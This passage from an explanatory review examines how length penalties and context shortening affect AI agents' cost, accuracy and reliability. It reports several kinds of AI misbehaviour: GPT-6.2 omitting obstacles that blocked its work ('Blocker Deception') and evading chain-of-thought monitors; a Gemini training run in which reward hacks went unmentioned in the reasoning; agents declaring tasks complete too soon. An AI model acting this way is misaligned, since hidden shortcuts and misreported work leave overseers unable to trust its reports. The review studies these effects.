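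They also added a consistency term to the training objective, which penalises the model when its next words would differ depending on whether it saw the summary or the full history. Without this term, the seven-billion-parameter model began to write long, repetitive responses after about 50 training steps, and training collapsed at step 173. The term kept training stable but increased the time per step from 98 seconds to about 934.

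The summaries kept the context small. In web searches of more than ten turns, the agent's context averaged 3,211 tokens per turn, about a quarter of the full history. In searches of five to ten turns, it averaged 5,311.

FoldAct's accuracy was competitive with its rivals' but not always better. On HotpotQA, its answers matched the expected wording exactly 29.5% of the time, compared with 22.7% for the best rival of the same size. That rival scored higher, 41.5 to 38.5, on a measure that gives credit for partial overlap. Shao and colleagues couldn't train a version on full histories because training ran out of memory, so we don't know whether summarising reduced accuracy, or by how much.

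The consistency term also trains the model to depend less on its context. The model can satisfy the term as intended, by extracting everything useful from the summary. But because the formula compares the model with itself, the model could also satisfy it by ignoring whatever is in the full history but not in the summary. An agent trained this way might overlook a detail that contradicts its summary. Giving it a document that conflicts with the summary would show which one it follows, but Shao and colleagues tested only accuracy, stability and cost.

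A more direct way to reduce context is to distil a prompt into the model's parameters. The developer trains the model to respond without the prompt as it would with the prompt, and no longer pays to send it on every turn. This suits instructions that rarely change. It carries a similar risk, because a model that has absorbed a company's old refund policy may keep applying it after a new policy appears in its context. Tests of such a model should include prompts that contradict what it absorbed, as well as the ones it trained on.

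### Shortening context at run time

Developers can also shorten the context of a finished model. Su, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReFold*, compared six strategies on the same 50 software-repair tasks, with a context limit of 16,000 tokens:

- keep the whole history
- clip older tool results to a fixed length
- mask older tool results with placeholders
- prune the parts of tool results that seem irrelevant
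- move older text to a store from which the agent can recall it
- replace the history with a summary, which they call compacting

Only compacting reliably kept the agent within the limit. Under the other five strategies, between 38% and 86% of runs exceeded it, because the agent's own commands and reasoning accumulate along with the tool results.

Each summary took about 38 seconds to write, and the typical task needed four, so compacting added about two and a half minutes. The summaries accounted for 14% of the cost of each task. Pruning used a small scoring model, which added only about five seconds. Masking needed no extra model, but it kept changing text that the provider had cached, so the share of text that could be reused fell from 84% to 23%. The lost discount made up 31% of the cost. By these figures, an average task cost about 16 cents with masking and 11 cents with compacting.

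Su and colleagues also measured how much text was permanently lost, meaning that the agent could neither restore it nor recover it by rereading an unchanged file. Clipping, masking, pruning and compacting each permanently lost between 17% and 48% of all the text that tools had returned.

The agent still solved tasks despite these losses. In separate runs, Su and colleagues gave one 27-billion-parameter model different context limits and compacted its history when it filled three-quarters of the limit. With the largest limit, the history never needed compacting.

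| Context limit | Tasks solved, of 50 | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256,000 | 38 | 965,000 | 19.5 cents | 9.8 minutes |
| 64,000 | 37 | 882,000 | 18.5 cents | 9.8 minutes |
| 32,000 | 37 | 664,000 | 15.3 cents | 10.7 minutes |
| 24,000 | 37 | 621,000 | 15.5 cents | 11.4 minutes |
| 16,000 | 38 | 450,000 | 13.5 cents | 11.6 minutes |

The smallest limit cut token use by 53% but cost by only 31%, and tasks took 18% longer. With only 50 tasks, a real loss of several percentage points could go unnoticed. The tasks typically took about 50 steps, whereas an agent working for hundreds of steps would have to rely on summaries of summaries.

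Su and colleagues' own method, ReFold, makes every removal reversible. It replaces repeated text with a pointer to the first copy, and steps the agent has marked as finished with a one-line note. The software keeps the full history, and the agent can restore any step with a command. ReFold changes old text only once every three steps, so most of the cache stays valid. With the 256,000-token limit, the agent solved 38 tasks both with ReFold and with its history unshortened, but ReFold reduced the cost per task from 19.5 cents to 12.9. Over five tests and two models, the change in the number of tasks solved ranged from one fewer to three more out of 50.

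A long history can make an agent worse. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined a system in which several agents used a billion tokens trying to speed up a program for graphics processors. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens. From then on, the agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they didn't call any tools. Restarting them didn't help, because each one resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

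Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative in which every agent starts each session with a fresh context. The software around the agents stores the programs and test results and gives each agent only what it needs for its assignment. When using GPT-5.5 to optimise a different program, this system matched the final result of the best conventional one with 93% fewer tokens.

A short test could easily have missed the benefit of separate contexts. The task was scored by the number of processor cycles the program needed, so lower was better. When the agents' contexts were not kept separate, the program needed 5 to 11 more cycles over 100 million tokens, but 224 more over a full run of a billion. Damage from a badly designed limit could take just as long to appear.

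All these limits applied at run time, to models that had not been penalised for using context during training. The results show only that an agent can work well with a small context if the software preserves the right information.

### When the agent forgets its own work

The risk of losing important information grows with the length of the task. Nong and colleagues checked 55 searches in which their software had removed a tool result containing evidence for the answer. In 44 of them, the agent had already recorded the evidence in its reasoning, which the software keeps. The other 11 were all among the 32 searches with more than 40 tool calls, so a test limited to shorter searches would have found no loss.

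Yang and colleagues describe a more complete failure during one of T1's training runs. When the context filled up, the software requested a summary of the work so far, but the requested length didn't fit the space available, and 98.3% of the attempts to write a full summary failed. After a failure, the software kept only a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated earlier work, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more attempts at the task ran out of time.

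The run did not crash, and it kept producing attempts and rewards. The agents just seemed to have become inefficient, which a length penalty is supposed to fix. Yang and colleagues argue that a penalty would have left the memory failure in place. It could also have made matters worse, because an agent that has lost its notes needs extra turns to recover the information, and a penalty would have discouraged those turns.

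An agent may take more turns because it is doing more useful work, collecting reward for unnecessary work, or redoing work it has forgotten. A penalty is appropriate only for the unnecessary work. To tell these cases apart, Yang and colleagues recommend checking what the agent still remembers after each summary and whether it repeats steps whose results it has lost. A memory fault in Claude Code, covered in the next section, shows that an agent can also forget and repeat work in a product with many users.

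### Waiting time

A training run can put pressure on a model to finish faster even if the reward doesn't depend on time. For each training step, T1's software started about 560 attempts, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest, so that a few slow attempts wouldn't delay everything else. In one step, it cancelled 48 of 561.

Slow attempts tend to be on the hardest kinds of task, so cancelling them removes hard tasks from the training data. A cancelled attempt earns no reward of any kind, so the model isn't penalised for being slow, but it gets less training on the tasks that take longest. Yang and colleagues accept this in exchange for faster training, but list it as a limitation because T1's remaining failures were concentrated in these tasks. A developer who logged only the completed attempts wouldn't notice that hard tasks were being removed.

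A large context can cause delays at run time, because each session takes up memory on the server. Su and colleagues ran more and more sessions at once on the same two processors, with and without ReFold. They set no tight limit on context.

| Sessions at once | Solved with the whole history, of 50 | Solved with ReFold, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38 | 38 |
| 16 | 31 | 38 |
| 32 | 20 | 35 |
| 48 | 7 | 32 |

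The model was the same throughout. When 48 sessions ran at once and kept their whole histories in context, requests waited nine seconds on average for a place on the server, and the typical task took 90 minutes instead of 10. Most of the extra failures were probably tasks that ran out of time. Using less context made long tasks more likely to succeed here, but a test that ran only a few sessions at once would have shown no benefit.

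An agent can also save time without reasoning less, by working on several things at once. Sun and colleagues trained a version of their folding agent that could open several branches in parallel. It read 110 web pages per question instead of 80 and was about as accurate (61.3% compared with 62.0%). They suggest that these questions suit a search that follows one lead at a time. Long-MDR's reward rules out this saving, because an attempt with more than one tool call in any turn gets no reward.

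Zhang and colleagues found that 15 agents working in parallel finished their optimisation tasks about seven times faster than a single agent using the same total number of tokens. The larger teams learned less from each result before starting the next experiment, and a quarter of the way through the token budget they were as much as 337 cycles behind the single agent. By the end, they were within four cycles of it. The best team size varied from task to task.

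## Cost-saving changes in deployed systems

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that worsened its coding agent, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. Anthropic made the first change to reduce waiting time. The three changes altered settings, stored history and instructions, but not the models' parameters, so they are evidence about run-time limits and how easily a developer can miss the harm, not about training with a length penalty.

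| Change | Intended saving | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | Waiting time, tokens | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | Cost and delay on resuming | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits added to the instructions | Output tokens | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

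### Less effort, less memory, fewer words

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster, and it made users' allowances last longer. Anthropic made medium the default and explained why in a message in Claude Code.

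Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added a startup notice and a selector to show them that they could change the setting, but most stayed on medium. After more complaints, it restored the high default, and it later set an even higher default for Opus 4.7. The complaints don't measure how much quality fell, and some users may have noticed a decline because the message had told them to expect one. Still, the episode shows that an optional saving can affect most users, because few people change a default.

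The second change concerned Claude's past reasoning, which normally stays in its context so that it can see on later turns why it made an edit or called a tool. The cached copy of a session expires after a period of inactivity, and the next request is billed at full price for the whole history. Anthropic planned to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, and then go back to sending the full record. Yang and colleagues had found that editing an agent's history can cost more than it saves because it invalidates the cache, but this design was sensible since the cache would already have expired.

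A bug made the software clear the reasoning again on every later turn, so that only the latest block survived. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning from the current turn. It kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Each clearing also caused a cache miss, which probably raised costs, and Anthropic believes these misses are why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected.

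Other agents perform well after losing much of their text. Nong and colleagues' search agent drops most of its tool results but keeps all its reasoning. In context folding, the agent writes down what it found before the software deletes the text. Claude Code's bug discarded the reasoning without giving the model a chance to save the important parts first.

Opus 4.7 uses more output tokens than its predecessor, and Anthropic says this makes it better at hard problems. A few weeks before the release, Anthropic began adjusting Claude Code for the new model. To reduce its output, Anthropic added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final response, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, so Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

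After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits immediately. An agent often uses the text between tool calls to note what it has found and what it will try next, so a 25-word limit could plausibly remove useful notes. Anthropic does not report testing this explanation, and it says the limits caused harm in combination with other changes to the instructions.

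Anthropic also trained Opus 4.7 to be less wordy. That can't explain the whole drop, because Opus 4.6 also showed a drop. But the training may have had its own side effects, which removing a line from the instructions would not reveal.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the harm

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback.

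The clearing bug was especially hard to find because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an automated test that runs a task from start to finish would never create one. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and trials by employees. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

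The 3% drop under the word limits would be hard to detect. If it was a fall from 80% of tasks completed to 77%, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts with each set of instructions to have an 80% chance of finding it, or somewhat fewer if both sets were tried on the same tasks. A developer who runs many evaluations and looks at the worst result will also sometimes find a drop that is due to chance, but this one is more convincing because it appeared in two models.

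The lower default effort is a different kind of failure, because Anthropic's tests did detect a small loss. Anthropic judged the faster responses worth it and its users disagreed, which better evaluations would not have settled.

Anthropic could easily undo all three faults once it found them, and it withdrew the word limits four days after introducing them. If training had produced the same behaviour, Anthropic would have had to retrain the model or return to an older one.

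Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever the instructions change, and to release any change that might reduce quality gradually. A gradual release would especially help in interpreting complaints, because complaints from users who still had the old version would provide a comparison.

### Price per token and the final bill

The clearing bug probably made sessions more expensive even though it removed tokens from them. Price lists can also mislead, because a model that is cheap per token may use many more tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight commercial models in pairs on nine sets of tasks. In 55 of the 252 comparisons, or 21.8%, the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. A later version of the paper, with 12 sets of tasks, including some for agents, found reversals in 32% of comparisons.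 That version also replaced at least one of the models, so the agent tasks may not account for the whole increase.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, was listed at $3.50 for a million input tokens plus a million output tokens, against $15.75 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But running all nine sets of tasks cost $643 with Gemini and $527 with GPT-5.2. On one competition problem about a lottery, both models reached the right answer by much the same method and wrote final answers of about equal length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 tokens of reasoning and Gemini used 11,749. At the listed output prices, the reasoning and final answer together cost about 1.4 cents for GPT-5.2 and 3.7 cents for Gemini.

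To check the cause, Chen and colleagues set the price of reasoning tokens to zero, and the average number of reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8, out of 28 pairs. For agents, the number of turns also mattered, and one model could take ten times as many turns as another on the same task. The largest reversal was 28-fold, but it compared Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5, which apparently wasn't using extended reasoning. Among models that all used it, the largest reversal was about sixfold.

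Moon (2026) points out in *The Price of Thinking* that the comparison leaves out quality. A model may be cheap because it stops before solving the problem. Moon therefore took the total cost of all answers to problems from the 2026 AIME, including wrong ones, and divided it by the number of correct answers.

| Model and effort | Right answers | Cost per attempt | Cost per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
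| GPT-5.6 Terra, default | 28 of 30 | 2.3 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5, default | 137 of 150 | 7.0 cents | 7.7 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5, set to high | 139 of 150 | 8.0 cents | 8.7 cents |
| Claude Fable 5, default | 30 of 30 | 21.6 cents | 21.6 cents |

According to Anthropic's documentation, Sonnet 5's default effort is high, so the two Sonnet rows should describe the same setting. However, setting effort to high explicitly cost about a cent more per attempt (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.0 cents), and Moon detected no difference in accuracy. Costs also varied widely within a row. Half of Fable 5's attempts cost less than about 10 cents, while one cost $1.99.

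Cost per right answer counts a wrong answer only as wasted tokens. That works for users who can recognise a wrong answer and try again. For users who can't, the two problems GPT-5.6 Terra got wrong may matter more than the 19 cents per attempt it saved compared with Fable 5. However, a difference of two problems in 30 could be chance.

The same calculation applies to a length penalty. Suppose a penalty makes each attempt at a task 30% cheaper but lowers the success rate from 90% to 60%. If an attempt originally cost $1, the average cost of a completed task rises from about $1.11 to about $1.17. The developer would record a large saving in tokens per attempt, but users who retry failed tasks would pay more.

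### Fewer tokens in GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, for example, OpenAI says Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026).

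Lower prices explain only part of that saving. OpenAI cut the price of fresh input and output tokens by 20% and of cached input by 60%, so even a bill entirely for cached input would have fallen only to 40% of the old one. Astra must have used at least 17% fewer tokens to bring the cost below a third of what it was, unless a larger share of its input was cached.

*OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (micjm, 2026), by an outside developer, reports the same tendency in ordinary work. It compares each model's token use with its opponents' in Agent Duel, a system that gives the same real task to two models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used about as many reasoning tokens as other models, but their successors used far fewer. If nothing had changed, a fall this large would occur about once in 150 comparisons for Astra and once in 7,700 for Sol. Total output also fell, though the evidence for that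 is somewhat weaker.

The developer calls the new models "underthinking outliers", but a token count alone can't show that a model thinks too little, because a better model may need less reasoning. The only way to tell is to assess the quality of its work.

Astra doesn't always write less, either. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) asked the old and new versions, at several effort settings, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The request is very short, so nearly all the cost is for output, and dividing the cost by the output price gives a rough token count.

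| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18.37 cents, 3,700 tokens | 11.55 cents, 2,900 tokens | −21% |
| Extra high | 33.85 cents, 6,800 tokens | 17.70 cents, 4,400 tokens | −35% |
| Maximum | 63.21 cents, 12,600 tokens | 88.71 cents, 22,200 tokens | +75% |

Because there was only one drawing per setting, much of this could be due to chance. The result is still a reason to compare the two versions at several effort settings before concluding that one is more economical.

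### Unreported obstacles

On most of OpenAI's own alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce them.

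The savings in tokens may be the cause. Reporting a missing file takes a sentence or two, and a model that has learned to be brief might leave them out. Similarly, when Feron and a co-author trained models with a length penalty, the penalty made refusals more often terse and unexplained. The success of the Codex instructions also resembles the result of the pair's spelling test, in which the model went back to its careful method when asked.

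But this compares only two commercial models, which may differ in training data, reward and much else. A reward for appearing to finish a task would also train a model to skip over obstacles, even without a token penalty. Instructions could correct the habit in either case. OpenAI could test the explanation by training two versions that differ only in a length penalty. A cheaper first step would be to run Astra at several effort settings and check whether it omits more when it reasons less. That would measure only the run-time effect.

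The new models' other faults have no single clear cause. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several from the system card. OpenAI found that the models had become less resistant to hostile prompts and adjusted what they refuse. Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Shorter reasoning might make monitoring harder, as Guan and colleagues expect, but so might greater capability. Mowshowitz adds that tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them, so alignment may have declined despite unchanged scores on the alignment tests.

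User complaints are also hard to interpret. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers saw the models declare tasks complete too soon, which a heavy length penalty might cause. They also saw the models get stuck in unproductive loops, which a length penalty should discourage. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, so their complaints may not describe the models most people use.

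### A penalty on what the reasoning mentions

In one case, the training pressure on written reasoning is known. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its chain of thought as well. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns a high score without doing the task as intended, such as a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

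Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

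If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and 126 at the end, the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the 61% fall in related terms greatly exaggerates any improvement in behaviour. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the penalty was working.

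In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the scoring process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change in wording. The increased use of shortcuts could have another cause, since reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit its scoring without any such penalty. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

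Google's accidental penalty differed from a length penalty because it targeted a single subject, so the model was rewarded for leaving that subject out. A length penalty rewards the removal of any token, so deleting a repeated calculation earns the same reward as deleting an admission of the same length. Feron and a co-author even found that models trained with a length penalty admitted more often that they had relied on a hint. Shorter reasoning also saves tokens, whereas omitting the word "hack" only removes a piece of evidence.

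Length penalties carry the same risk of misjudging a model's behaviour, because they act on the chain of thought that monitors read. A model could stop admitting to a shortcut because the admission adds tokens without improving its score. Fewer mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning could therefore mean either fewer shortcuts or fewer admissions, so developers who use a length penalty should look for shortcuts in the finished work itself.

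## Experiments with penalties designed to avoid the harm

A uniform penalty per token applies even to problems the model can't yet solve, doesn't adjust for difficulty, and can reward giving up. Researchers have tried to fix these faults by changing the reward, usually one fault at a time. Most of the new rewards reduce token use with little or no loss of accuracy, but hardly any of the experiments measured anything except accuracy and length.

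### Waiting until the model can solve the problem

Correctness gating penalises length whenever an answer is right, even if the model gets that problem right only once in eight attempts. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter gate. It samples eight responses to each problem and penalises length only if all eight are right. Responses no longer than the median of the eight lose nothing, and the penalty rises linearly from 0 at the median length to 1 at the longest response.

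For example, a model might give eight correct responses to a problem, with a median length of 4,000 tokens and a maximum of 8,000. A response of 3,500 tokens scores 1, one of 6,000 scores 0.5 and the longest scores 0. If one of the eight had been wrong, the other seven would all have scored 1. A uniform penalty of 0.0001 per token on correct responses gives scores of 0.65, 0.4 and 0.2 in both cases.

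Li and colleagues trained MiMo-7B-RL, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, on 113,000 mathematics problems, and drew a tenth of each batch from problems it had mastered. They compared their method, the mastery gate, with two fixed penalties starting at 18,000 and 26,000 tokens. The mastery gate shortened responses faster and gave a better balance of length and accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. But the fixed penalties didn't apply to responses below those lengths, which accounts for some of the difference in speed. A penalty that applied from the first token would have been a more useful comparison.

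| Training steps | Reduction in length | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 points |
| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 points |
| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 points |
| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 points |

The paper's summary describes savings of 20–40% with comparable or higher accuracy, which is generous given these figures. To recover the accuracy, Li and colleagues add a training stage with no length penalty, but this removes much of the saving. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 15 steps of compression cut response length by 21%, but after 145 steps of recovery the saving was only 10%. After a second round of both stages, accuracy was about a point higher than at the start and responses were 3% shorter. The shortest responses, which were to easy problems, stayed short, and saving tokens does the least harm on those problems.

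When Li and colleagues continued compression for too long, every model they tried collapsed and gave wrong answers immediately, with no reasoning. They suggest that the models learned to score better by failing on purpose, which avoids the length penalty. Their formula doesn't really support this, because a right answer never scores below 0, the score for a wrong answer. A simpler explanation is that the models also began to give short responses to problems they hadn't mastered. Once all eight responses to a problem are wrong, every advantage is zero, so nothing in the training restores the missing reasoning.

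The safe length is the median, so it also falls as the model writes less. Half the responses are normally still longer than the median, and the longest loses a full point whether it exceeds the median by 10 tokens or 10,000. Li and colleagues therefore stop compression when accuracy begins a sustained decline, which protects only the abilities the developer is testing at the time.

### The mastery gate on a coding agent

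The same researchers applied the gate to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, and tested it on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. In one run, they compressed its responses to mathematics, code and logic problems, with no agent tasks. In the other run, they compressed a version that reasons at length while it works as a coding agent. The penalty applied to tokens, not to turns or tool calls.

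| Model | Repairs completed | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without extended reasoning, before | 73.4% | 110 | not reported |
| After compression on ordinary problems | 72.3% | 96 | not reported |
| With extended reasoning, before | 72.1% | 96 | 105,000 |
| After compression on agent tasks | 70.3% | 46 | 34,200 |

The losses amount to about five and nine repairs out of 500, and either could be due to chance. In the second run, the tokens used per completed repair fell by about two thirds, from about 146,000 to 49,000. This is more direct evidence about long tasks than most of the agent studies offer, because the penalty applied during training. The gate probably helps, because the penalty applies only after every attempt has succeeded, so an agent can't gain by abandoning a task.

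The experiment included no comparison with a uniform penalty or with the same training without a penalty, so the gate's own contribution is unknown. The score also counts only completed repairs, so it wouldn't show whether the agent had stopped testing its own work or was reporting obstacles less often.

The compressed agent also wrote less on single questions. Its responses were 25% shorter on the 2025 AIME, where accuracy fell by 1.2 points, and 44% shorter on GPQA-Diamond, where accuracy rose by 1.2 points.

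### Adjusting for difficulty

*ExpThink* sets a separate target for each problem. The training program records the length of the model's shortest correct answer so far. A correct answer within 10% of that length gets a reward of 1, a longer correct answer gets 0.5, and a wrong answer gets 0. If the shortest so far is 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 2,100 tokens gets 1 and a correct answer of 20,000 tokens gets 0.5. A uniform penalty of 0.0001 per token would give the 20,000-token answer −1, less than a wrong answer gets with correctness gating.

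*ExpThink* also scales rewards by the number of right answers, dividing by that instead of GRPO's standard deviation to avoid the cancellation the latter causes. On a hard problem with one short right answer, one long right answer and six wrong ones, the short right answer gets an advantage of +0.41, the long one +0.16 and each wrong one −0.09, so training still makes the long answer more likely. On an easy problem with four short right answers and four long ones, the short ones get +0.03 and the long ones −0.03, where GRPO would give +1 and −1.

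The reward for a long right answer makes a great difference, as tests on R1-Distill-1.5B showed.

| Reward for a long right answer | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9% | 12,019 | 81.0% | 4,636 |
| 0 | 7.9% | 1,510 | 43.6% | 314 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 2,781 | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0.5 (default) | 28.8% | 5,350 | 82.2% | 1,417 |
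| 0.7 | 35.8% | 7,557 | 84.8% | 2,343 |

The default setting appears to lose no accuracy compared with the original model, but it scores seven points lower on the AIME than the milder setting. The comparison with the original model is misleading in the same way as in Arora and Zanette's experiment, where accuracy held steady while the penalty prevented an improvement. *ExpThink* has no run in which long and short correct answers earn the same reward, and it leaves a comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning at equal computing time to future work.

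The record length has a weakness too, because it can only fall. One lucky guess of 100 tokens would set a target of 110 for the rest of training. Every properly reasoned solution would then still earn something, but only half the reward.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, question the assumption that harder problems deserve longer reasoning. They sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models and found that length mattered mainly on questions the models got right between 25% and 75% of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaked near the average length of a correct response. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because length can't affect accuracy much on a question that a model almost always gets right.

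Their method penalises or rewards length on each question, depending on whether shorter or longer responses are more often right. It sorts 16 responses to the question by length and counts the right answers in each half. If the shorter half has more, it subtracts length ÷ 6,144 from each response's reward, where 6,144 tokens is the response limit in training. If the longer half has more, it adds the same amount, and if the halves tie, it ignores length. A right answer of 3,072 tokens therefore earns 0.5 on a question where short responses do better and 1.5 where long ones do. A wrong answer of that length earns −0.5 or 0.5 respectively. The length term never exceeds 1, so a wrong answer can't outscore a right one to the same question.

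He and colleagues also trained the models with the uniform version, which always subtracts. Qwen3-4B's responses got shorter at first but later grew longer again, mostly because its wrong answers did. The researchers suspect that continued pressure to shorten responses had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. A reward that always favoured length did no better and eventually produced repetitive responses.

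The main comparison covers four mathematics tests. It includes ALP and DAST, two other methods that adjust the penalty for difficulty.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 11,078 |
| Correctness only | 54.8% | 7,767 |
| ALP | 54.9% | 7,389 |
| DAST | 44.1% | 11,811 |
| He and colleagues | 57.4% | 6,907 |

Training for correctness alone accounts for about four-fifths of the saving, probably because the limit of 6,144 tokens acts as a length penalty on a model that usually writes far more. The new reward adds 2.6 points and saves a further 11%. This improves on the control, but by much less than the comparison with the original model suggests.

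The signal is also noisy, since one extra right answer in either half is enough to set its direction. He and colleagues recalculated it from a random eight of the 16 responses. When the full group had a direction, the recalculated signal matched it only about 74% of the time. They consider this stable, but it seems a weak basis for deciding whether to reward or penalise length on a single question. The errors may average out over thousands of questions.

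### Learning from the shortest right answer

In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) add a fixed amount to the advantage of the shortest correct answer in each group and leave length out of the reward. In a group with four correct answers and four wrong ones, adding 0.2 would give the shortest correct answer an advantage of +1.2, the other correct answers +1 and the wrong ones −1. A long correct answer keeps the advantage it would have had in ordinary training, whereas a uniform penalty would reduce it.

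On seven mathematics benchmarks, they compared the method with a fixed penalty that starts at 4,096 tokens and with their own runs of ShorterBetter and LC-R1.

| Training | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B tokens | R1-Distill-7B accuracy | R1-Distill-7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 8,809 | 55.6% | 7,624 |
| Correctness only | 69.5% | 5,689 | 60.6% | 7,384 |
| Shortest right answer | 71.3% | 4,716 | 61.7% | 6,448 |
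| Fixed penalty | 66.3% | 4,712 | 61.6% | 5,585 |
| ShorterBetter | 60.9% | 3,302 | 61.1% | 5,144 |
| LC-R1 | 60.2% | 4,420 | 61.3% | 5,940 |

On Qwen3-4B, the new method and the fixed penalty led to outputs of almost exactly the same length, and the new method was five points more accurate. Few comparisons of length rewards isolate the effect of the method this well, because in most of them the output lengths differ too.

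On R1-Distill, every penalty in the table looks harmless, even against the control. On Qwen3-4B, ShorterBetter and LC-R1 each lost about nine points compared with the control. Many of the reassuring experiments on length penalties start from R1-Distill, whose outputs may be unusually easy to shorten, perhaps because the model had no earlier reinforcement learning. Developers shouldn't expect the penalties to do as little harm to a stronger model.

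Wang and colleagues also propose a warning sign that takes no extra work to monitor. Within each group, they check whether right answers tend to be shorter or longer than wrong ones. Right answers were shorter at the start of training, which they call overthinking, and this tendency faded as length penalties took effect. They would call it underthinking if right answers became longer than wrong ones. The comparison is unreliable as a diagnosis because a mistake can itself make a response longer, but a steady drift during training is still worth investigating.

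However, their own method doesn't adjust for the warning. For example, a group might have right answers of 2,500, 6,000 and 7,000 tokens and wrong ones of 2,000 and 3,000. The right answers are much longer on average, but the method still gives the extra credit to the 2,500-token response, which is well below the group's average of 4,100. The method also can't guarantee a particular length. When Wang and colleagues added the fixed penalty to save more tokens, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell to 67.5%, below the control's.

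### Charging less for useful steps

All these rewards treat a response as a whole. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) varies the penalty within a response. A small text classifier labels each passage as setting up the reasoning, carrying out a calculation or revising earlier work, and a passage can have more than one label. The method builds on DECS, which already penalises some tokens more than others. It cuts the penalty by 10% for passages that only set up the reasoning and raises it by 10% for passages that repeat an earlier sentence.

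The adjustments are tiny. In a correct answer half as long as the formula's maximum, the reward for a token is 1.1 with no penalty and 1.05 with the ordinary penalty. It is 1.055 for a token in a reasoning passage and 1.045 for one in a repeated passage.

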